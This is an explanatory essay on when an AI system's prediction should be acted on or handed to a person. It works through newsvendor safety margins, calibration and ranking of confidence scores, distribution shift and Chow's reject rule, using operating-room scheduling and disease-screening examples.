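# When an AI system should hand a case to a person: predictive uncertainty and unequal error costs

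## What is being decided, and what must be known to decide it?

Many AI systems make predictions that lead to actions, such as a hospital program reserving an operating room or a software agent sending a payment. Every such prediction is somewhat uncertain, so whoever runs the system has two decisions to make. The first is how much margin to add to the prediction so that the more costly kind of error happens less often. The second is whether to act on the prediction or send the case to a person, which is called deferral. Inventory theory has a formula for the margin called the newsvendor rule, and machine-learning researchers call the choice not to answer the reject option. Both decisions require the costs of the possible errors and an estimate of how uncertain the system is about the particular case.

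A single best guess, however good, is not enough to make either decision. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day costs 1, and getting wet without one costs 3. If the chance of rain is 30%, the best guess is a dry day, but that guess alone does not show whether to carry the umbrella. Leaving it at home costs 0.9 on average (0.3 × 3) and carrying it costs 0.7 (0.7 × 1), so carrying it is better, as it is whenever the chance of rain is above 25%.

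Hospitals face the same difficulty when they book operating rooms. Ng, Gabriel and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression*, describe a large American health system where the default booking was the mean duration of the procedure. The mean is a reasonable estimate of how long an operation will take, but booking only that much time lets a good share of operations run over, and an early overrun delays later operations in the same room. Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero (2026), in *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling*, argue that this makes such schedules fragile in practice, though they look efficient on paper. Leaving rooms empty is also expensive. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* cites an estimate of $36 to $37 for each minute of operating-room time.

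### Two operations with the same mean

Suppose a system predicts how long an operation will take, and the hospital must reserve the room in advance. Each minute of overrun costs 4 (the underage cost, for providing too little), and each idle minute costs 1 (the overage cost, for providing too much). Operations A and B both have a mean duration of 120 minutes. Their standard deviations, which measure how far durations typically stray from the mean, are 10 minutes for A and 40 for B. An experienced scheduler can check a case at a cost of 30, and we assume for now that the check removes the prediction error entirely.

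The best guess is 120 minutes for both operations, so it is no reason to give them different margins or to have the scheduler look at only one.

The 4 and the 1 are round figures that keep the arithmetic easy. Real costs are hard to estimate. *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) worked backwards from the times that one hospital reserved for heart surgery to the costs that would make those times sensible. Taken at face value, the bookings implied that an idle minute cost about 60% more than a minute of overrun, the reverse of the example. But other research had found that surgical services tend to underestimate how long their own operations take. When the analysis allowed for forecasts 20% too short, the same bookings implied that overrun was about twice as costly as idle time.

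### From one number to a distribution

The best guess leaves out the predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to all possible outcomes for one input. For operation B, it might include a 16% chance of running past 160 minutes. A quantile gives the value that corresponds to a chosen probability. The 0.9 quantile is the duration that the operation has a 90% chance of not exceeding. If durations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, it is 133 minutes for A and 171 for B. The buffer is the amount added to the central forecast, so a 90% chance of finishing within the planned time requires a buffer of 13 minutes for A and 51 for B.

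Caserta and colleagues write the planned duration in this way, as a mean plus a buffer large enough to keep the chance of overrun below a chosen level. Their formulas also show how much larger the buffer must be when the shape of the curve is unknown. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, guaranteeing a 90% chance of avoiding an overrun for every possible shape takes a buffer of three standard deviations, which means 150 minutes for A and 240 for B. Few real operations have the worst possible shape, so most of that extra time would be wasted.

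B needs four times A's buffer because its uncertainty is four times as large. Uncertainty whose size differs from case to case is called input-dependent (or heteroscedastic), and surgery durations have a lot of it. Among the thirty most common procedures in the records Ng and colleagues studied, epidural injections varied least in duration, while exploratory abdominal surgery and major burn surgery varied most. They trained neural networks to predict a spread for each operation as well as a mean, and nearly all of the improvement was in the predicted distributions rather than the best guesses. The typical (root-mean-square) error of their best network was 43.4 minutes, against 43.5 for the most accurate network that assumed one spread for every operation. But by their likelihood scores, the network with case-by-case spreads put about 1.8 times as much probability density on the actual durations,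 on a geometric average, as the best constant-spread model.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

These probabilities are of use only if they match what happens. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the answers to which a model attaches a confidence of 0.7, 70% should be right; of all the operations for which a hospital reserves the 0.9 quantile, 90% should finish in time. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts predictions into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

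ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

If a model assigns 0.9 confidence to its answers on a hundred questions and gets 80 right, and assigns 0.6 on another hundred and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and their average, the expected calibration error (ECE), is 0.05. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

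A forecaster can have a good expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless for deferral. Suppose a system gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and two forecasters estimate its chance of being right on each case. The first always states the base rate, 0.7. The second states 0.9 for 500 cases, of which 450 turn out right, and 0.5 for the other 500, of which 250 turn out right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If people have time to check half the cases, the first forecaster's estimates don't help them choose which half, and a random half would contain about 150 of the 300 errors. The half that the second forecaster rated 0.5 contains 250. As Höltgen explains, calibration on a set of events determines how many of them will occur but not which ones.

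The first forecaster lacks ranking ability, which is how well a confidence score orders right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counted as half a win. The first forecaster, whose confidence is constant, scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the second scores about 0.74.

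For deferral, ranking seems at least as useful as calibration, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful in deployment. A forecaster that gives every case the same probability can be calibrated, but it can't show which cases to hand to a person. Ranking is not enough by itself, however. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor 0.25. In a risky task where the operator trusts only answers above 0.9, it would send every case to a person.

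Real systems can behave much like the constant forecaster. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small language models of the Qwen2.5 family on 842 items, of which the models got 28% right. They compared the confidence that the models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence, once recalibrated, had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, because it stayed close to the overall success rate. But it had only half the resolution of sample agreement, where resolution measures how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence groups. An engineer who chose between the two signals by ECE would therefore have picked the one that is worse at finding errors.

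Whole distributions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of a hospital's operations are like A and half like B, and a forecaster gives every operation the pooled distribution, with a mean of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of about 29. If A and B each follow a normal curve, the pooled 0.9 quantile is 154 minutes, and 90% of operations do finish within that time. But nearly all the overruns are B operations. One in five B operations runs past 154 minutes, while the A operations get 34 extra minutes that they almost never need.

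### Noise and ignorance

A predictive distribution can be wide for two reasons. One is noise in the outcome, called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the same surgeon may take longer to operate on one of two patients with identical records because that patient bleeds more. The other is gaps in what the model has learned, called epistemic uncertainty, such as when its training data include too few operations of some kind to estimate how long they take. More training data normally reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

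Ignorance is common in surgery because many cases have little history to learn from. *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice* (Dexter, Fahy and Epstein, 2026) estimates from Florida's surgical records that in 2024 about 44% of hospital cases involved a combination of procedures that the hospital performed only once or twice in that quarter. For such cases, the paper recommends methods that can start from the surgeon's or scheduler's own estimate, which is the real-world counterpart of the 30-unit check in the example. A scheduler may well know things that the system's data do not contain, but no scheduler knows which patient will bleed, so assuming that the check removes all error overstates what the scheduler can know.

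The rule that more data reduces ignorance but not noise has exceptions. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something new about each case can reduce noise. For example, a scan that shows scar tissue would make some of what had looked like chance predictable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some ignorance remains after any amount of data of the usual kind. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. The task is to predict a label in a second region, where it depends on a hidden bit that was also set by a coin flip. A million examples from the first region carry no information about that bit, but a single example from the second reveals it. The source of additional data therefore matters. A hospital cannot learn how long its first major burn operation will take by recording a thousand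 more colonoscopies.

### When the new cases differ from the old

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a clear case, satellite images under simulated cloud, in which the cloud changes the image but not the land below. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, even if the inputs look the same.

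Covariate shift alone can make the forecaster with the pooled distribution miscalibrated. If the hospital takes on more difficult patients until 80% of its operations are like B, the share that finishes within 154 minutes drops from 90% to 84%, even though nothing about A or B has changed. A forecaster with a correct separate distribution for each operation stays calibrated. Concept shift makes both forecasters miscalibrated. If a new technique adds 20 minutes to every B operation, about 22% of them will overrun the old 171-minute booking, up from 10%, and nothing in the patients' records will show the change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because the relation between input and outcome is what a supervised model estimates.

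The two kinds of shift are harder to tell apart when new inputs fall outside the old range. The usual measure of concept shift compares the old and new outcomes for the same input, but a hospital's first heart transplant has no old outcome to compare. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the measure can then take any value. They instead match new cases mostly with nearby old ones and compare outcomes across the matched pairs. This gives a definite number, but it requires defining what makes two cases near.

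## How large should a safety margin be when one error costs more than the other?

Suppose first that the system's predictive distributions are correct. The best booking for an operation then depends only on that operation's distribution and the two error costs. The rule that connects them is much older than machine learning. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should keep for unpredictable withdrawals. Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak gave the problem its modern form in a 1951 paper on inventories. It is called the newsvendor problem after a textbook example in which a newspaper seller must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

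### The value of one more minute

Let D be the duration of the operation and q the number of minutes that the hospital books. Write cu for the underage cost (4 per minute of overrun) and co for the overage cost (1 per idle minute). The expected cost of a booking is then

C(q) = cu × E[max(D − q, 0)] + co × E[max(q − D, 0)]

where E stands for the average over the predictive distribution. Let F(z) be the probability that the operation finishes within z minutes. Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, write the same cost as a sum over individual minutes. A minute inside the booking is idle if the operation has already finished, which has probability F(z). A minute beyond the booking adds to the overrun if the operation is still going, which has probability 1 − F(z). Hence

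C(q) = co × ∫₀^q F(z) dz + cu × ∫_q^∞ (1 − F(z)) dz

Booking one more minute moves that minute from the right-hand integral to the left-hand one. It saves cu × (1 − F(q)) in expected overrun and adds co × F(q) in expected idle time. As the booking grows, the saving shrinks and the added cost rises, so the hospital should keep adding minutes until the two are equal:

cu × (1 − F(q)) = co × F(q), and therefore F(q) = cu ÷ (cu + co)

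The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, and the best booking is the quantile of the durations at that level. If durations come in steps and no booking makes F(q) equal to the ratio, the best booking is the shortest one for which F(q) exceeds it.

Operation B has a mean of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of 40, so the 121st minute has a 50% chance of being needed. Adding it saves 2 on average (0.5 × 4) and costs 0.5 (0.5 × 1). At 171 minutes, which is long enough for 90% of such operations, a further minute has a 10% chance of being needed, so adding it saves 0.4 on average and costs 0.9. A 90% booking is therefore too long at these costs. It would be right if a minute of overrun cost nine times as much as an idle one.

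The two costs affect the booking only through their ratio. If the costs are equal, the critical ratio is 0.5 and the best booking is the median, so a symmetric distribution needs no buffer, however wide it is. If idle time is the more expensive error, the buffer becomes negative. The heart-surgery bookings that Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla studied, taken at face value, imply a critical ratio of about 0.38, which means booking less than the median duration.

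The formula assumes that every minute of overrun costs the same. If the tenth minute sends a whole surgical team into overtime, the hospital can still compare the gain and loss from each extra minute, but the answer is no longer a simple quantile. People also find the rule hard to follow by intuition. In experiments they tend to order too close to expected demand, and researchers now look for the same tendency in language models.

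### The two operations again

With costs of 4 and 1, the critical ratio is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. On a normal curve, the 0.8 quantile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Operation A, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, therefore gets a buffer of 8.4 minutes, and B gets 33.7 minutes. The bookings are then about 128 and 154 minutes.

To see what these buffers are worth, we need the expected cost of any buffer b when durations follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ:

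C = co × b + (cu + co) × σ × L(b ÷ σ), with L(z) = φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of z, so σ × L is the expected overrun in minutes. At the best buffer, the formula reduces to (cu + co) × σ × φ(0.84), or 5 × σ × 0.28. This gives 14.0 for A and 56.0 for B, an average of 35.0 if the hospital performs equal numbers of each. These amounts are the residual cost left after the best automatic choice, and they determine whether the scheduler's check is worth its cost.

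Now suppose that the hospital must add the same buffer to every operation. The best shared buffer is the one with which 80% of all operations finish in time, and that is about 16 minutes: 94.5% of A operations and 65.5% of B operations then finish within their bookings, for an average of 80%. The costs are:

- Operation A: 16 + 5 × 10 × L(1.6) = 16 + 50 × 0.0232 = 17.2
- Operation B: 16 + 5 × 40 × L(0.4) = 16 + 200 × 0.2304 = 62.1

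The average is 39.6, so separate buffers save 4.6 per operation, or 12%. With no buffer, the average would be 49.9. A single buffer that reflects the unequal costs therefore achieves about two-thirds of the possible saving, and knowing which operations are uncertain achieves the rest.

### Learning the quantile from past cases

In practice, the hospital doesn't have a correct distribution of operation times, but it can use records of past operations to find which booking would have cost least. Suppose six similar operations took 95, 105, 110, 120, 140 and 190 minutes. Booking 120 minutes for each would have cost 410 in total, booking 140 would have cost 330, and booking 190 would have cost 380. The best choice is 140, the shortest booking that would have been long enough for at least 80% of the operations.

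Statisticians call this cost, 4 for each minute over and 1 for each minute under, the pinball loss. Its standard form scales the two costs to add up to 1, here 0.8 and 0.2. Minimising it gives a quantile, here the 80th percentile, just as minimising squared error gives the mean. This is because raising the booking slightly lowers the total cost by 4 per added minute for every past operation that overran it and adds 1 for every operation that finished early, and these changes cancel when one operation in five overran.

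Chen and Ma studied how quickly this method's cost approaches the best possible cost as records accumulate. With n records, the excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/n if durations are reasonably dense around the right quantile, and to 1/√n in the worst case. They also proved that no other method can improve on these rates. By a standard large-sample approximation, the expected excess for operations like B is about 57 ÷ n, so a hundred records would reduce it to about 0.6, which is small compared with the unavoidable cost of 56.

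But few operations have a hundred close precedents, so a model has to learn from operations that differ in procedure, surgeon and patient. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, does this by making the quantile a function of the case's features and choosing the function with the lowest total pinball loss on past cases. Ban and Rudin (2019), in *The Big Data Newsvendor*, popularised the method for inventory decisions. One of their versions calculates the quantile as a weighted sum of the features. Another takes a weighted quantile of the past cases most like the new one, with the closest cases weighted most. *Deep Neural Newsvendor* (2023) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that is trained on the newsvendor cost and outputs the order quantity directly.

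The alternative is to estimate a whole distribution for each case and read off the 0.8 quantile. If the hospital later decides that overrun is only twice as costly as idle time, it can read a different quantile from the same distribution, whereas it would have to retrain a network that learned only the 0.8 quantile. The hospital can also calculate the residual cost from the whole distribution, but not from a single quantile, and it needs that cost to decide whether to ask a person.

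Fitting a whole distribution also uses the data more efficiently, provided its assumed shape is right. If durations follow a normal curve, estimating the 0.8 quantile directly takes about 1.5 times as many records as estimating it with the same precision from the mean and standard deviation. For the 0.97 quantile, it takes about 2.3 times as many, because so few cases lie that far out. If the assumed shape is wrong, more records will not correct the resulting error.

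In *Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery*, Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches at a German online grocer that aimed to meet demand 97% of the time. Under the newsvendor rule, that target implies that a missing unit costs about 32 times as much as a surplus one. They forecast daily demand for five fresh products, training each model on the previous twelve months. For every product, the model with the lowest cost let the mean, the spread and sometimes the shape of demand vary with the features. Its cost was up to 25% below that of ordinary linear regression.

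This favours whole distributions, but less strongly than it first appears. Ulrich and colleagues tried five versions with different assumed shapes, and the best one differed from product to product. A grocer would have to pick the shape before seeing the costs, and a wrong pick can be expensive. The Poisson version, which forces the variance to equal the mean, fell far short of the 97% target for grapes. The two methods that estimated quantiles directly came closer to that target than the models with an assumed shape, but they did not have the lowest costs. A method can be calibrated, meeting demand on the right share of days, and still put its large buffers on the wrong days.

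Both approaches require records of what happened, and the margin used at the time can hide this. A hospital sees the full length of an operation even if it overruns, but a shop that sells out never learns how many more customers would have bought. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) shows that collecting more of these incomplete records does not solve the problem by itself, but that a little deliberate overstocking helps a great deal. With 50 past observations, replacing one with a day of high stock reduced the worst-case excess cost of a standard correction method by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about 61%.

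### When is it worth estimating a separate spread?

The 12% saving in the operation example depends on how much the spreads differ and how unequal the costs are. The table shows the average cost per operation as both vary, assuming that half the operations have one spread and half have the other, all durations are normally distributed, and an idle minute costs 1.

| Cost of a minute of overrun | Standard deviations | One shared buffer | Separate buffers | Saving |
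|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 40 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 0% |
| 4 | 20 and 30 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 10 and 40 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 12% |
| 19 | 10 and 40 | 70.2 | 51.6 | 27% |

When both errors cost the same, neither operation gets a buffer, so there is nothing to adjust. With spreads of 20 and 30 minutes, a shared buffer is nearly as good as separate ones, and a hospital might reasonably use it. These figures assume that the hospital knows each spread exactly, so a real system would probably save less.

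Sales data from Yaz, a German restaurant chain, fit this pattern fairly well. Yaz must decide each day how much calamari, steak and lamb to prepare. A test on 672 days of its sales compared two forecasting systems, both built from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One predicted mean demand and added a single buffer based on all its past errors. The other used the newsvendor cost in training and chose each day's quantity directly. With a critical ratio of 0.95, which makes a shortage 19 times as costly as a leftover, the cost-trained forest reduced costs by 7.3% for steak, 6.3% for calamari and 1.6% for lamb, though only the calamari result was clearly more than chance. When shortages and leftovers were equally costly, the two systems differed little.

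The forest that lost used one buffer for all days, so the comparison mixes the value of learning decisions directly with the value of adapting to uneven uncertainty. It therefore doesn't show that a system should learn decisions directly instead of forecasting first. In simulations where every day was equally uncertain, the cost-trained forest sometimes did slightly worse, because the single buffer was based on all past errors and so was more stable. *A data-driven newsvendor problem* (Huber, Müller and colleagues, 2019) found that data-driven methods beat traditional ones in most cases, but most of the benefit came from better forecasting. Combining forecast and decision in one neural network made no significant difference.

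Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) isolated the effect of spread more directly in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*. They simulated a year of stock decisions for 153 products of a consumer-goods company, using its real forecasts and sales. For 47% of the products, the size of the forecast errors depended on the forecast volume. They ran their method twice, once with a spread that varied with the forecast volume and once with a fixed spread for each product.

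On average, the varying spread did not significantly change the amount of stock or the share of demand met. It seemed to help more where errors depended more strongly on forecast volume. Between products at the 25th and 75th percentiles of a test for this dependence, the benefit differed by about 0.9 percentage points of demand met. This evidence is weak (p = 0.044), and dividing the products into two groups showed no significant difference. Forecast volume is only one possible sign of uncertainty, so a model with more informative features might yield a larger benefit.

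A good forecast combined with a simple rule can perform well. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry in an inventory contest with 599 store-product pairs, where a lost sale cost 1.0 and a unit left in stock cost 0.2 per week. Its forecasting model produced only point forecasts, and a separate, simple rule turned them into stock targets that reflected the two costs. One contest with six rounds of orders isn't conclusive, but the result fits the operation example, where most of the saving came before anyone distinguished A from B. A system's operator should probably set the cost ratio first and then check whether errors differ in size from case to case.

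### When only the mean and variance are known

The buffers above that use 0.84 standard deviations assume a normal curve. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf considered the case where the mean μ and standard deviation σ are known but the curve could have any shape, and chose the booking with the lowest worst-case expected cost across all possible shapes.

The derivation is short. With a buffer b = q − μ, the expected cost is

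C = co × b + (cu + co) × E[max(D − q, 0)]

and only the expected overrun depends on the shape. The overrun equals half of |D − q| + (D − q). The average of |D − q| can't exceed the square root of the average of (D − q)², which is √(σ² + b²). So the expected overrun is at most ½ × (√(σ² + b²) − b). Putting this maximum into the cost and setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b ÷ √(σ² + b²) = (cu − co) ÷ (cu + co)

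which solves to Scarf's rule:

q = μ + (σ ÷ 2) × (√(cu ÷ co) − √(co ÷ cu))

For costs of 4 and 1 the buffer is ½ × (2 − ½) = 0.75 standard deviations, or 7.5 minutes for A and 30 for B. (For outcomes that cannot be negative, such as durations, the full rule has an exception: if the critical ratio is below σ² ÷ (μ² + σ²), which is 0.1 for B, the best worst-case choice is to provide nothing.)

For B, if four operations in five take 100 minutes and the fifth takes 200, the mean is still 120 and the standard deviation is still 40. With 150 minutes booked, each short operation leaves 50 idle minutes and each long one overruns by 50, so the expected cost is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 × 4 = 80. This is the highest expected cost that any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can give for this booking.

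Scarf's buffer, which allows for every shape of distribution, is 30 minutes, smaller than the 33.7 minutes for a normal curve. It is also far smaller than the two standard deviations that B would require if the hospital wanted an 80% chance of finishing on time under every shape. This is because a guarantee about the chance of overrun treats a ten-second overrun as a failure, while Scarf's rule counts its cost, which is almost nothing.

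At this cost ratio, the assumed shape of the distribution hardly matters. If durations follow a normal curve, Scarf's buffer raises B's expected cost only from 56.0 to 56.2. The two rules give very different buffers when the costs are very unequal. At a critical ratio of 0.99, the buffer is 2.3 standard deviations under the normal curve and 4.9 under Scarf's rule, because rare, very long operations then account for most of the cost, and the mean and variance give little information about them.

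Scarf's guarantee holds only if the mean and variance are right. Suppose a new technique adds 20 minutes to every B operation and the hospital still books 150 minutes. The expected cost can now reach 88, above the guaranteed maximum of 80. If instead the mean is right but the standard deviation is 80 minutes, the expected cost can reach 169. Conformal versions of the newsvendor rule, which set the buffer from held-out outcomes, also avoid assuming a shape for the distribution, but their basic guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones.

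Errors of this kind are common where conditions change. In *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues studied a year of daily demand for a brand of drinking water. Each month they computed 95% confidence intervals for the mean and standard deviation, then checked whether the following month's values fell inside them. The mean did in 2 of 11 months, and the standard deviation in 1 of 11.

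Liu and colleagues propose a rule that also considers distributions with a different mean or variance, but penalises them more the further they lie from the estimates. A profit-maximising seller who follows this rule always orders the same amount as under Scarf's rule or less. That result does not carry over to the hospital, where booking too little is the worse mistake. Their analysis of the remaining loss applies more generally. The part that comes from estimation error disappears as records accumulate, but the part that comes from distribution shift does not depend on the number of records.

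## When is it cheaper to ask a person than to act?

The hospital should ask the scheduler to check an operation if the check removes the error and costs less than the operation's residual cost. C. K. Chow worked out this kind of comparison for character-reading machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine can leave an uncertain character to a person, which takes that person's time but may cost less than a wrong character.

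### Chow's rule

Suppose a system can take several actions on a case x. Let r(x) be the expected cost of the cheapest action, and let cr be the review cost. If a review always gives the right answer, the rule is:

defer if r(x) > cr, and otherwise act

The system's decision on one case does not change the cost of any other, so the total cost is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option in every case. It can act, at an expected cost of r(x), or ask a person, at a cost of cr, so it should act when r(x) is lower than cr. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states this rule for any set of error costs. The rule needs a correction when reviewers have a queue, because each deferral then delays later ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds the cost of that delay to the cost of the review.

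If every error costs the same amount ce, and the system's best answer is right with probability p, then r(x) = (1 − p) × ce. The system should act when this is no more than cr, which means when

p ≥ 1 − cr ÷ ce

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for software agents built on language models. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If an error costs fifty times as much, the threshold rises to 98%. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

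Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases that the system rejects at each threshold. Suppose a system rejects every case with an error risk above 20%, and lowering the threshold to 19% makes it reject another 2% of cases. Those cases each had a risk of about 19.5%, so the change removes errors equal to about 0.4% of all cases. Adding up many of these steps gives the whole trade-off between errors and reviews without any labelled cases, provided the system's risk estimates are accurate. Each step prevents fewer errors per review than the one before.

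### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Suppose a system screens for a condition such as a disease. A miss costs 50, a false alarm costs 5 and a review costs 1. If the condition has probability p, the answer "absent" has an expected cost of 50 × p, and the answer "present" has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − p).

| Probability of the condition | Expected cost of "absent" | Expected cost of "present" | Cheapest choice |
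|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.95 | Answer "absent" |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 4.75 | Review |
| 0.09 | 4.5 | 4.55 | Review |
| 0.50 | 25.0 | 2.5 | Review |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 1.25 | Review |
| 0.90 | 45.0 | 0.5 | Answer "present" |

Answering "absent" has a lower expected cost than a review when 50 × p is below 1, which means p is below 0.02. Answering "present" has a lower expected cost than a review when 5 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 0.80. The system should act alone when p is outside these two thresholds and defer to a person when p is between them.

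A single confidence threshold can't determine when to defer. The system should defer when p is 0.03, even though it is 97% sure that the condition is absent, but act when p is 0.82, even though it is only 82% sure that the condition is present. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, find a similar difference between thresholds for warnings that river water is too warm for salmon, with costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The system can give an all-clear without review only if the risk of error is below 1%, but it can issue a warning with a risk of up to 33%.

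As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold a case's probability falls on, not its precise value. In the screening example, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.3 or 0.6, but it changes between 0.01 and 0.03.

If no reviewer is available, the system should switch from "absent" to "present" at p = 5 ÷ 55, or about 0.09, where the two answers have equal expected costs. The expected cost of the better answer is highest at that point, at 50 × 5 ÷ 55, or about 4.5, so no case is worth reviewing if a review costs more than that. The range of probabilities worth reviewing narrows as the review cost approaches this limit. It runs from 0.06 to 0.40 at a review cost of 3, and from 0.08 to 0.20 at a review cost of 4.

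The peak at 0.09 also matters when reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases. Muric and Minton (2026) show in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* that if both errors cost the same, reviewers should get the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5. With costs of 50 and 5, reviewing cases near 0.09 is more useful, because a review prevents an expected loss of 4.5 at that probability, compared with 2.5 at 0.5.

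Doctors know the two thresholds from the work of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that, without a test, a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease is above a threshold. When a test is available, there are two thresholds. The doctor rules out the disease below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* adds that a test has a cost and is worth doing only if the result could change the treatment. Likewise, a human review has a cost and is worth requesting only if it could change what the AI system does.

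*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) used labelled data to set the range of scores in which a neural network for diagnosing diabetes should reject a case rather than diagnose it. When a rejection cost 12.5, a miss 100 and a false alarm 50, the network should reject only scores between 0.20 and 0.25. When a miss cost 400 and a false alarm 200, with the cost of rejection unchanged, the range widened to between 0.10 and 0.90. In a small test set, that wider range included 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones.

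At error costs of 50 and 25, Tortorella found no case worth rejecting, even though the rejection cost of 12.5 was below the limit given by the formula above, 50 × 25 ÷ 75, or about 16.7. The results differ because Tortorella credited the network with a reward for each right answer and none for a rejected case, so rejection cost the lost reward as well as the 12.5. That is reasonable if nobody settles the rejected case. If a reviewer will settle it correctly, the reward is not lost, and counting it as lost overstates the cost of deferral.

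### The cost that the buffer leaves

An operating room has many possible bookings instead of two possible answers, but Chow's rule applies in the same way. The newsvendor rule finds the cheapest booking, and r(x) is the residual cost at that booking. To calculate it, we can start from a form of the expected cost given in *Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024):

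C(q) = (cu + co) × (q × F(q) − T(q)) + cu × (μ − q)

Here T(q) is the part of the mean duration μ that comes from operations lasting no more than q minutes. At the best booking, F(q) equals cu ÷ (cu + co), so the terms that contain q on its own cancel:

residual cost = cu × μ − (cu + co) × T(q)

For a normal curve, this gives the formula used earlier for A and B, (cu + co) × σ × φ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the booking.

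For any smooth distribution, the residual cost also equals cu × co ÷ (cu + co) multiplied by the gap between the average duration of operations that overrun and the average duration of those that don't. The fraction is 0.8 here, so the residual cost is 0.8 × 70 = 56 for B, where the gap is 70 minutes, and 0.8 × 17.5 = 14 for A, where it is 17.5 minutes. A fraction of the same form, 50 × 5 ÷ 55, gives the highest review cost worth paying in the screening example, where the two outcomes are one unit apart.

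The scheduler's check costs 30, so the hospital should pay for it before a B operation but not before an A operation. If half the operations are of each kind, the average cost per operation is 35 with no checks, 30 if the scheduler checks everything, and 22 if the scheduler checks only B. A forecaster that gave every operation the pooled distribution would estimate a residual cost of 39.6 per operation and defer them all, making the average cost 30 instead of 22. These figures still assume a perfect check.

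The hospital should choose the best buffer before comparing the cost of a B operation with the cost of a check. With that buffer, the operation costs 56 on average, so the hospital should decline a check costing 60. If it booked only the mean, the operation would cost 79.8 on average, and the check would seem worthwhile.

### Regression with a reject option

Machine learning researchers have studied the same decision for numerical predictions, usually with squared error as the loss. The best prediction is then the mean outcome for the case, and its expected loss is the variance. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, prove that the best system abstains when the variance for the case exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, extend the result to penalties that differ from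 case to case.

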